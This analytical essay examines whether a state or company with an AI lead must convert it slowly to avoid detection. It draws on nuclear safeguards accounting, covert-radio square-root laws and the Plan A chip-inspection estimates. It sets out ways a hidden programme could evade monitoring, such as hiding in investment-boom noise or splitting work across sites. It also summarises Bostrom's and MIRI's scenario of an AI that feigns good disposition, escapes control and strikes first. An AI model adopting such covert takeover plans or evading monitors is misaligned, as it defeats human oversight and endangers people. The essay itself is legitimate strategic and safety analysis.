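# The tradeoff between conversion speed and detectability of an AI lead

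## What is the claimed tradeoff between speed and secrecy?

The claimed tradeoff applies to a state or company that has pulled ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence. On this view, better AI gives its owner lasting power only after the owner has converted it into factories, money or weapons. Conversion leaves traces that others can see, and faster conversion leaves more of them, so a leader who wants to stay hidden has to go slowly. If rivals respond slowly, or conversion is quick, the leader may do better to reveal its advantage and race.

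### Why a lead is not yet power

An *AI lead* is the time a state's or company's rivals would need to match its most capable AI. A laboratory with a lead has computer files, the machines that run them and the people who understand them. *Conversion* is the work of turning that lead into industrial capacity, wealth or weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should handle AI that surpasses humans, warns that a state can pioneer a breakthrough and still fall behind if it fails to work the new capability into its operations.

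Converting an AI lead can take a great deal of work. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened an online reading group's session on whether a single project could come to dominate the world. The group was reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI that far exceeds human ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He wrote that a 1,000-fold rise in productivity would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and a 10,000-fold rise would give it a modest fraction of world output. Ten-thousandfold growth takes a little over thirteen doublings. A developer that starts with a hundred billion dollars needs just under seven to reach the same size. The time required therefore depends heavily on the *doubling time*, which is how long converted capacity takes to double when the leader hides nothing.

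The end goal is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term that goes back to Bostrom's book. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not convinced that AI can provide this, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which would be hard in a world with nuclear weapons.

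Conversion can take three routes, and the industrial route requires the most physical construction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes it in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In his account, once AI has solved robotics, labour becomes fully automated, robot factories multiply, and the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year. An *industrial explosion* is fast, compounding growth of this kind, in which AI and robots build more robots and factories. The *build-out* is the construction this growth requires, including power plants and data centres.

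Wealth is a second route. In *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next session, one participant imagined an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on still more powerful AI. Another participant answered that the world would close the stock markets for good before it tolerated such dominance by one actor. A week earlier, Christiano had said he thought it significantly more likely that others would seize many of a dominant firm's productive assets by force than that a productive firm could start stealing the world's resources and get away with it. Both seem right that money is a weak form of power, since it works only as long as other people honour it.

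The third route is weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones, and robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent owns. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent, crediting the American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. The war shows how much a technological lead can matter, but the coalition could use its lead only because it had already built guided munitions and night sights and shipped them to the Gulf.

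The tradeoff applies most to routes that need a lot of steel, electricity and floor space, and some weapons need very little of these. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sorts the paths to dominance partly by their material precursors: a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium, a bioweapon takes a wet laboratory, and a cyberweapon takes only a computer. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, before any wide deployment, if they could paralyze an opponent's forces by hacking them. If he is right, a leader could skip most of the visible work, and the tradeoff would hardly apply.

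### The argument, step by step

The argument below combines points that different writers have made, usually while discussing something else. No single text appears to set it out in full.

1. To turn an AI lead into industry, wealth or weapons, the leader has to do things that outsiders can observe: build plants, buy chips and machinery, draw electricity, sell products, test weapons.
2. The faster the leader converts, the more of this activity it has to fit into each month.
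3. Rivals detect a large amount of activity more easily than a small amount.
4. A leader who wants to escape detection must therefore convert more slowly than it could in the open.
5. So if rivals react slowly, or if an open build-out is quick, the leader gains more by revealing its lead and racing than by hiding.

The *footprint* of conversion is the set of observable traces in the first step. Aschenbrenner expects a footprint like this to alert the Chinese government to what is at stake. The signs he lists are mostly commercial and include exploding AI revenue, companies worth ten trillion dollars, and trillion-dollar computing clusters.

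Hiding is not necessarily worse just because it is slower, since a slow programme that nobody interrupts can beat a fast one that provokes a response. Which does better depends on how much slower hiding is, how long the lead lasts, and how soon rivals can respond.

The *speed tax* is the factor by which concealment slows the leader's conversion. Suppose, for illustration, that capacity doubles every six months in the open. With a speed tax of three, it doubles every eighteen months in secret. Over two years, capacity would grow sixteenfold in the open but only about two and a half times in secret.

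The two years in that example are arbitrary. The leader actually has until rivals develop equally good AI by their own efforts, whether or not they have noticed that they are behind. This period is the *lead lifetime*. Secrecy about factories does not lengthen it, because the rivals' researchers keep working regardless. It may also be short. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that racing ahead often speeds competitors up, because AI knowledge leaks and they rapidly copy and reverse-engineer it. It also argues that a lasting commercial monopoly is unlikely, since AI products have few of the network effects that protect a first mover. A short lead lifetime hurts the hidden programme most, because it has done the least by the time rivals catch up, but if the lifetime is short enough, the open programme fails too.

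*Reaction time* is the time from a rival's first sign of the conversion to a response that takes effect. It covers working out what the sign means, deciding what to do, and doing it. The response could be a crash programme of the rival's own, an embargo, sabotage, or a *preventive attack*, launched now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The fear behind such attacks is old. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power that follow from it, as a cause of war.

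Lead lifetime and reaction time both limit how long the leader has, but they start at different points. A rival's ordinary research erodes the lead from the start, while its reaction begins only when it sees signs of the lead. Revealing the lead therefore starts the reaction at once. The two conditions in the argument's last step, slow rivals and a quick build-out, together require the leader to finish enough of the build-out before the rivals' response takes effect.

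### Where the parts come from

The idea that an AI takeover would have a hidden stage followed by an open one comes from Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 8* summarises his scenario in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improvement. In the third phase, *covert preparation*, it forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be well-disposed, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the last, *overt implementation*, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition. In Bostrom's account, the AI moves from the third phase to the fourth once it is too strong to need secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, still describes takeover this way. In MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a superintelligence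 gives nobody cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed, and any visible activity before then probably serves to distract.

In these scenarios, the AI is hiding, even from its own developers. A government or company that conceals a lead also has to worry that its thousands of employees, its suppliers or its electricity bills will reveal it. Bostrom suggests that an AI could start a self-replicating weapon from a microscopic stock and leave giant construction projects until it has nothing left to fear. An AI following that plan loses hardly any speed to secrecy, because it has almost nothing bulky to hide. The tradeoff begins to matter when the leader has to build on a large scale while its rivals can still respond.

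The argument that a modest lead could be worth so much comes from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher. He was responding to people who expected AI to advance gradually across many competing projects, with none far enough ahead to dominate. He accepted their premise that the future would be, in Christiano's phrase, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still dominate.

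Kokotajlo applied the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about nine games in ten, to the war-making ability of states. He claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. His examples include the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910, and the best warships of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships made obsolete within a decade. If a thirty-year lead was enough for such an advantage then, and change is now 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 0.3 years (a little under four months) and 3 years should be enough in future.

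No state managed a thirty-year lead over the other great powers during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo also had to explain how an AI project could get so far ahead. In his toy model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published discoveries, so the project that hoards the most has the most to work with, and its lead over the runner-up grows even though the rest of the world together discovers more. He expected research to speed up enormously but leaks and spying to rise only slightly, because people and institutions would stay much as they are. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. He pictured the leading companies "going quiet" early in the transition and living on money from investors or governments, while their lead shrinks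 from a year to six months.

Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30% or more, and called his case an argument by analogy. Some of his arithmetic is loose. He equates the six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes it 5 to 50 years, so he must be assuming that change has accelerated further by then. At the slow end of that speed-up, the lead is worth five years, far short of thirty.

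A bigger gap lies between having ideas and having built things with them. The Germany of 1939 would have terrified the world of 1910 because it had already converted the analogy's thirty-year lead into tanks and aircraft, which a laboratory that hoards its discoveries has not done. Kokotajlo's argument for secrecy is strongest before conversion starts and weakens as it proceeds. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out anyway. He explains the failure by saying that whole economies leak far more than AI projects do. But as an AI project converts its lead, it comes to resemble an economy, with suppliers, customers and a payroll.

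### Hiding the system, the conversion or the purpose

"Keeping the lead secret" can mean several things, and a leader may manage one of them without the others.

A company can hide the AI system itself, so that rivals do not know how capable it is. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could do this even through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the systems pass human ability in every interesting domain. The essay says this secrecy would be viable without the special security of a state project, and that the company might find it desirable. The company would not need to build a factory to do this. If it built one later, keeping the AI system secret would hide only the reason the factory was so productive, not the factory itself.

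A leader can hide the conversion without hiding the AI model. The model might be well known and on sale to anyone, while the drone plant it designed runs in a tunnel. The leader then has to conceal deliveries, power lines and workers, and this is mostly why secrecy slows the conversion.

The leader can also build in full view and hide only the purpose. A factory for delivery drones looks much like a factory for military ones until someone fits the warheads, and a data centre looks the same from above whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to design missiles. This kind of concealment probably slows the leader least, since it can build as fast as it likes as long as the cover story holds. The speed tax might be close to one, meaning almost no slowdown. The step from "rivals can see the activity" to "the leader must slow down" leaves out this possibility, because rivals can see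 a factory without recognising a bid for dominance.

Rivals can also make the opposite mistake and see a threat where nobody has planned one. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers interpreted the work of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently tied the company's capabilities to American state power.

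## Is faster conversion easier to detect?

Faster conversion puts more construction into each month, so rivals have more to see at any one time, but a slower programme gives them more months to look. Which effect is larger depends on how rivals find out, because speed affects the chance of detection differently for a leaked document, a row of new factories and a gradual change in a country's electricity figures.

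### What grows with speed

Capacity grows by 100% in a year if it doubles every year, 41% if it doubles every two years, and 19% if it doubles every four years. (With a doubling time of T years, the yearly growth is 2^(1/T) − 1.) A leader with a hundred factories would have to build a hundred more in the next year at the fastest of these speeds and 19 at the slowest, so slowing down removes about four-fifths of the year's building sites, deliveries and new power lines. Slowing down doesn't reduce the power and materials that the existing hundred factories use.

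The industrial route leaves the widest range of traces. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how a fully automated economy would expand. Its output would be mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories instead of consumer goods. Few autonomous robots exist today, so investors would begin by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. A rival could notice this from price lists, without satellites. Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions of machines within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double. Growth in robot and machine tool production would therefore probably be noticeable earlier than growth in the power grid. However, Binder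 models a whole economy that builds in the open, and a programme confined to a few sites would move prices far less.

Outside researchers already follow one part of the build-out closely, using mostly public material. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research institute finds large data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their power capacity and computing power from the images, permits and company disclosures. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the public database, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the worldwide total. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 130% a year.

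Turning an AI lead into wealth takes less building but depends on customers and trading partners, so a firm that wants to double its money quickly has to take a larger share of its markets each month. Stock traders often split a big order into small ones over days or weeks, because a single large order would move the price against them.

Making weapons is factory work too, but weapons also need testing. A new missile probably needs about as many test flights in a slow programme as in a fast one. A slow programme spreads those flights over a longer period, but each one is just as easy to detect.

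Research that AI does inside existing data centres is the hardest to detect. The buildings are already there and the chips already draw power, so a company can assign half the chips to designing better AI without any new construction. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. It gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A leader can therefore extend its AI lead quickly in ways that are hard to detect.

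### Whether going slower helps

Suppose a leader has a project of fixed size, such as a set number of factories, and builds at a rate r, and that the yearly risk of detection is proportional to r to the power m. Building twice as fast then quadruples the yearly risk if m is 2, doubles it if m is 1, and leaves it unchanged if m is 0.

The project's duration is proportional to 1/r. Total exposure is the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, so it varies as r^m × 1/r, or r^(m−1). Going slower therefore reduces total exposure only if m is greater than 1.

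The table applies this to an imaginary project that rivals have a 50% chance of detecting if it takes two years. (If E is the total exposure, the chance that rivals detect the project at some point is 1 − e^(−E).)

| How the yearly risk depends on the build rate | Project takes one year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As its square (m = 2) | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| In proportion (m = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
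| As its square root (m = 1/2) | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Not at all (m = 0) | 29% | 50% | 75% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured m for a large industrial programme, and it surely differs between kinds of trace.

For leaks by workers, m is near 1. If each worker-year carries a small risk of a leak, a project that needs 10,000 worker-years carries the same total risk at any speed. In practice a slow project probably needs more worker-years, because guards, managers and maintenance crews have to stay until the end, and that pushes m below 1. For a large building in the path of a mapping satellite, m is close to 0. The satellite passes over equally often however fast the work goes, so a site that stays open twice as long appears in twice as many pictures.

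A real programme would face several of these risks together. Suppose that half of the same two-year project's exposure comes from a constant yearly risk of leaks, and half from a trace whose yearly risk rises as the square of the build rate. Stretching the project to four years doubles the exposure from leaks and halves the exposure from the trace, which raises the chance of detection from 50% to 58%. Finishing in one year does the reverse and also gives 58%. In this example two years is the safest duration, and a leader already taking longer than that would raise its chance of detection by slowing down further.

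When capacity compounds, total exposure depends on speed in the same way, but the risk is concentrated near the end. If the programme started small, its last doubling accounts for about half of the total exposure when m is 1 and about three-quarters when m is 2. When m is 2, a leader could build fast while its programme is small and slow down as it grows, but this would delay the last doubling, which supplies half of the final capacity.

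### How measurement error hides slow work

Converting slowly does help against a rival who is looking for a small discrepancy in noisy figures. An inspector might, for example, add up what enters and leaves a plant each month. Each monthly balance has an independent error of typical size σ. Over n months the errors partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of σ√n. If someone removes a total amount D during those months, the loss is D/(σ√n) times the typical size of the summed error.

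If D = 12 units and σ = 1, a thief who spreads the loss over 4 months leaves a discrepancy 6 times the typical error. Over 16 months the factor falls to 3, and over 36 months to 2. An inspector who accepts false alarms 5% of the time would almost certainly catch the 4-month theft, but would catch the 16-month theft about 91% of the time and the 36-month theft about 64% of the time. This corresponds to m = 2 in the earlier model, because halving the monthly loss cuts the statistical evidence in each month to a quarter and only doubles the number of months.

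The thief could instead steal from many plants at once and get the same result without slowing down. If each plant has its own independent error, 12 units taken from 36 plants in a single month also stand out by a factor of only 2. A leader that can divide its build-out among many sites may therefore be able to hide it statistically and still build fast, although each extra site needs its own staff, any of whom could reveal the project. AI Frontiers expects AI development to be spread over many laboratories and work sites, and doubts that either American or Chinese intelligence could watch them all.

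Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not take material from civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* distinguishes two ways of taking it. An *abrupt diversion* removes a *significant quantity*, roughly enough for one bomb, in a single action, while a *protracted diversion* removes that amount in small portions over an accounting period. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

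The IAEA's deadlines for detecting a diversion depend on how fast the diverter could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its glossary calls this *conversion time*, a nuclear term unrelated to AI, and gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their oxides and other compounds, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA set detection goals of roughly the same length for abrupt diversions. Inspectors should detect one within a month if the material is fresh and usable in a bomb, within three months if it is in irradiated fuel, and within a year if it first needs further enrichment or irradiation.

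*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the deadline for detecting a gradual diversion of fresh, bomb-usable material as one year from its start. A fast diversion is thus easier for inspectors to detect, but they have far less time to do so. The same would hold for a fast build-out. How long rivals then need to act is a separate question.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, calculated how much a diverter gains by going slowly. They modelled a plant that extracts plutonium from 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and divided its accounts into 60 periods of five working days. In one set of cases the diverter took 50 kg of plutonium, enough for about six bombs, in two blocks of six periods each. The tests best suited to that pattern caught the loss more than 97% of the time. When the diverter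 took the same 50 kg in a nearly even stream over all 60 periods, the best test caught it only about 9% of the time, hardly better than the 5% false alarm rate. When the steady diversion totalled 500 kg, the best test caught it about 94% of the time.

Constant measurement error protects the slow diverter in this plant more than random error does. The instruments measuring the incoming plutonium may be wrong by 1% in the same direction every time. About 250 kg arrives in each period, so the error comes to 2.5 kg a period and 150 kg over all 60 periods. Random errors come to only about 6 kg over the same time, because an error in counting the stock at the end of one period cancels out in the next. A steady theft looks just like a badly set instrument, while a sudden theft shows up as a change from earlier readings. Similarly, foreign analysts who always underestimate a country's electricity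 use by a few percent could miss a build-out that grew slowly within that margin for years, though they would probably notice a sudden jump.

The inspector also has to choose between certainty and speed. Avenhaus and colleagues found that inspectors get the best guaranteed chance of catching a diverter by ignoring the intermediate balances and testing the overall one, but this test gives no answer until the end. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* concludes that no test can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. A rival that waits for convincing statistical evidence about a leader's factories may therefore get it only after the leader has finished building.

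Actual plants are difficult to audit too. Kuperman and colleagues estimate that at a plant handling 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1%, accounting can be expected to reveal a loss only if it is at least 246 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs. Material is often missing for innocent reasons, because powder sticks inside pipes, scrap piles up in forms that are hard to measure, and operators make mistakes. Inspectors could set alarms to detect smaller losses, but this would also cause more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore the alarms or switch them off.

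*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a mathematical limit on this kind of hiding in radio communication. A sender, Alice, transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens for any sign of a transmission. Willie always hears random noise, and its total power over n time slots varies by an amount proportional to √n. If Alice keeps her own total power within that variation, Willie can do little better than guess whether she is transmitting, and she can send Bob a number of bits proportional to √n. If she tries to send a number of bits that grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob cannot read the message reliably.

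Engineers call this the *square-root law*. With 100 times as many slots, Alice can send only 10 times as many bits, so her average rate falls to a tenth. The proof assumes that she and Bob share a secret in advance. It also relies on the fact that, when her signal is weak, the evidence Willie receives in each slot grows as the square of the signal's power, which is the same m = 2 relationship as in the theft example. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that the law also holds when the noise is correlated across slots rather than independent.

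The square root severely limits a leader that wants to grow. If it hid only behind constant background noise, it would need four times as long to build twice as much unnoticed, and 256 times as long to build 16 times as much. Compounding growth reaches 16 times the starting capacity in four doublings. Building slowly can therefore hide a small, fixed quantity, such as the plutonium for one bomb, but not an industrial explosion, unless the noise grows as well.

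### Leaks, photographs and running plants

These results assume that rivals have only noisy totals. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015), a later article on covert radio, notes that Alice cannot hide her signal at all if Willie receives it without any noise. A defector with documents, or a sharp photograph of the inside of a drone factory, comes close to a noiseless signal. Such a disclosure exposes a slow project as surely as a fast one, and the slow project runs that risk for more years.

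Working in small portions can also mean more chances to get caught. In its training slides, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, tells analysts how to assess an insider who steals material bit by bit. They should treat each time the thief takes material or carries it out as an abrupt theft, and calculate the accounting system's cumulative chance of detection over the whole timeline. If a thief makes a hundred trips through the gate, each with a 1% chance of discovery, a guard has a 63% chance of catching at least one. A leader that hides its machinery purchases in many small orders has a similar problem, since any supplier might ask who the customer really is.

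Once a secret plant is running, it gets easier to find the longer rivals watch. A thief who wants to steal 12 units can take less each month by spreading the theft over more months, but a factory that needs a steady supply of electricity leaves the same discrepancy in the electricity figures every month. Over n months, the total discrepancy grows in proportion to n, while the combined size of independent errors grows only as √n.

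*Nuclear Reactor Safeguarding with Neutrino Detection for MOX Loading Verification* (2023) shows how detection can improve with longer observation. It models a detector that counts neutrinos, particles that leave a working reactor and pass through almost any shielding. After 45 days of readings, the test could miss the diversion of more than half of the reactor core. After 540 days, it could distinguish between reactors whose fuel loading differed by 7%. The model left out background signals, so a real detector would probably do worse, but longer observation should still help. A leader whose build-out takes many years gives rivals time to return to suspicious sites they are unsure about.

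### Cover from an investment boom

A leader may be able to hide more when the background is large and unsteady. Bash and colleagues report that Alice can exceed the square-root limit and send at a constant rate if the noise level fluctuates at random, because Willie then has no fixed baseline. She can also send more undetected if Willie does not know when she might transmit and has to listen for much longer than the message lasts.

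The AI industry provides a background of this kind. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four firms planned to spend 77% more than the year before on capital such as buildings and equipment. A secret $10 billion project would be about 1.4% of the $725 billion total. An analyst who estimated that total to within 5% would still have an uncertainty of about $36 billion and could miss the project in the spending figures, though someone might still notice it on the ground.

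Public tracking also has gaps. More than half of the world's AI computing power lies outside the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses the database, notes that only three of those sites are Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than the location of the chips. It also warns that satellite passes in June and November do not show what happened in August. Governments can do better with their own satellites and spies, but they too must choose which of hundreds of building sites to examine.

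A boom also makes false alarms more likely. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and activate plans for sabotage, when the Chinese were preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Rivals who know they could make that mistake will probably want stronger evidence before they act, which gives more time to a leader that really is trying to dominate them.

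At the same time, the boom funds more monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a model of data-centre activity that draws on satellite pictures. Customers use the model for forecasting, business intelligence and tracking construction, so they have commercial reasons to find an unexplained data centre, whether or not any government is looking for it.

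How long an investment boom can hide a secret programme depends on how fast the boom grows. Suppose the programme starts at 1% of the boom's size and doubles every year. If the boom grows by 20% a year, the programme will be about 13% as large as the boom after five years, which is much harder to overlook. If the boom keeps growing by 77% a year, the programme will still be under 2%. A leader that relies on the boom for cover can therefore grow only a little faster than the boom, and it loses much of its protection if investors become less enthusiastic.

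## How much does concealment slow an AI programme?

A leader that hides its work usually has less computing power, less money and fewer trading partners than it would if it worked openly. Most of these losses are hard to quantify. The most detailed estimate is for computing power and comes from a plan for stopping secret AI projects.

### Less computing power

Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters published Plan A in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team gives such a deal a 5–20% chance, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

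Under the deal, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other side could audit. The best-known figures come from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan. According to the essay, inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret military project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

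The 98.5% figure is plausible because the chips are so concentrated. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres, which governments could easily declare. Inspectors would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of the few companies that design and make them.

The plan's supplement on covert projects, quoted by a reader in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Alexander's 1.5% is slightly above the top of this range, so it is a cautious figure for how much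 could stay hidden.

A follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, estimates that an intelligence explosion would be 6 times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with 1/c of the computing power is about c^0.78 times slower (10^0.78 is about 6). The table applies this formula to cuts of different sizes.

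| Computing power left | Cut | Research goes slower by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.7 | 1.5–1.9 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 3.5 | 2.4–4.3 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 6 | 3.5–8 |
| 3.3% | 30-fold | 14 | 6–22 |
| 1.5% | 67-fold | 26 | 10–45 |

The last row overstates the handicap because it measures the 67-fold cut, to 1.5% of the world's chips, from the world total, and no single laboratory starts with all the world's chips. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the team's modelling says that a hidden project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the formula, it would be about 14 times slower. Thomas Larsen, another member of the team, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. If the open race would take one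 year, a hidden project would need about 14 years, which fits Alexander's figure of more than a decade. At the low end of the range, it would need only six years.

The same commenter estimates a roughly 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then. On these estimates, the deal breaking down is a greater risk to the parties than successful cheating.

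A much better algorithm could make the estimate wrong, because the number of hidden chips would then matter much less. Some readers of *AI 2040* expect researchers to find an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A keeps research public, so a hidden project would learn of the discovery at once, while the legal laboratories would have to stay below an agreed limit on capability. Another reader replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. The team's defenders point out that sudden leaps on small amounts of hardware have been rare, which is a fair reason to think such a leap unlikely.

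### Why the estimate depends on inspectors

None of these numbers applies to a leader in a world without inspections. The cheater in Plan A has to use hidden chips because auditors watch all the others. An unaudited company can do its secret research in the data centres it already runs, so its speed tax on research could be close to one.

Without inspections, a country could also hide far more than 1.5% of its chips. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report, based on an American official's account, that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on banned Nvidia chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. American officials were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. If the account is accurate, export controls alone did not stop DeepSeek from gathering enough chips to train a major model, though the officials eventually heard about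 it.

The cheater in Plan A also differs from a leader in that it starts roughly level with its rivals or behind them, and it benefits from research that everyone has to publish. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when an intelligence explosion is already well under way. A leader with a large software advantage might need fewer chips to do the same work.

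The estimate applies to AI research, and factories do not slow down in the same proportion. A drone plant with a tenth of the usual computing power may run well once someone has designed the drone.

### Lost revenue

Selling AI pays for chips, which produce better AI, which brings in more sales. A developer that hides its best model gives up at least part of this loop.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much revenue a company may give up by concealing its lead. It put its *run rate*, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. If growth was smooth over those five months, Anthropic collected almost $10 billion, compared with less than $4 billion if sales had stayed at the December level. A company that had hidden everything responsible for the growth would therefore have given up about $6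 billion in revenue by May, and over $3 billion more every month after that.

Revenue is not all profit, however, and serving customers uses chips. A company that stops selling can move those chips to research, so hiding may speed up its research at first. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, uses half of them to serve customers and doubles its total every year. A hidden competitor starts with the same number and uses them all for research, but it can afford only a quarter as many new chips because it has no sales.

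| | Research chips, open company | Research chips, hidden company |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| After one year | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| After two years | 200,000 | 175,000 |
| After three years | 400,000 | 275,000 |

The hidden company is ahead for more than a year. After three years it has about two-thirds as many research chips as the open company, which by the earlier formula makes its research about 1.3 times slower. If the same pattern continued, the ratio would approach one half and its research would approach being 1.7 times slower. These numbers are invented, but the delay before the hidden company falls behind is realistic, because a company keeps the chips it has already bought. A leader whose lead will last only a year may lose very little by keeping its best model off the market.

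The company would still have to persuade investors to pay for the chips. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog argues that AI progress would probably be much slower without broad deployment, because investors want a return. The reader sees the limited deployment of Claude Mythos as a warning to AI companies that they may not be able to earn much from more powerful models. A company could show investors its hidden model in private, but then more people would know about it.

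In 2026, two AI companies restricted access to new models rather than withholding them entirely. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and said that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

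The cost of restricting a model seems to depend on what else the company can sell. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $47 billion while Mythos Preview was still restricted, so its more widely available models presumably brought in most of the money. A leader could sell last year's model and keep this year's for itself. Until a competitor matched the newer model, the leader would lose only the extra that customers would have paid for it. But Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models for safety reasons and announced them publicly. The two cases show that a company can keep growing while it withholds a model, but they provide little evidence about the cost of hiding the model's existence.

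A state can replace the lost sales revenue with taxes. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could gather computing power equivalent to about 27 million H100s, with new hardware costing around $230 billion a year. That spending is almost five times Anthropic's revenue run rate in May 2026, and the computing power is 18 times that of the median hidden project in Plan A. A state with this much money would have more trouble explaining its chip purchases than replacing the lost revenue.

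### Lost trade and suppliers

A country that converts its AI lead into industry needs other countries' factories as well as its own. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers what it would lose by doing without them. His main question is whether the leading country could outgrow all the others until it produced over 99% of the world's output, but his discussion of trade also applies to secrecy.

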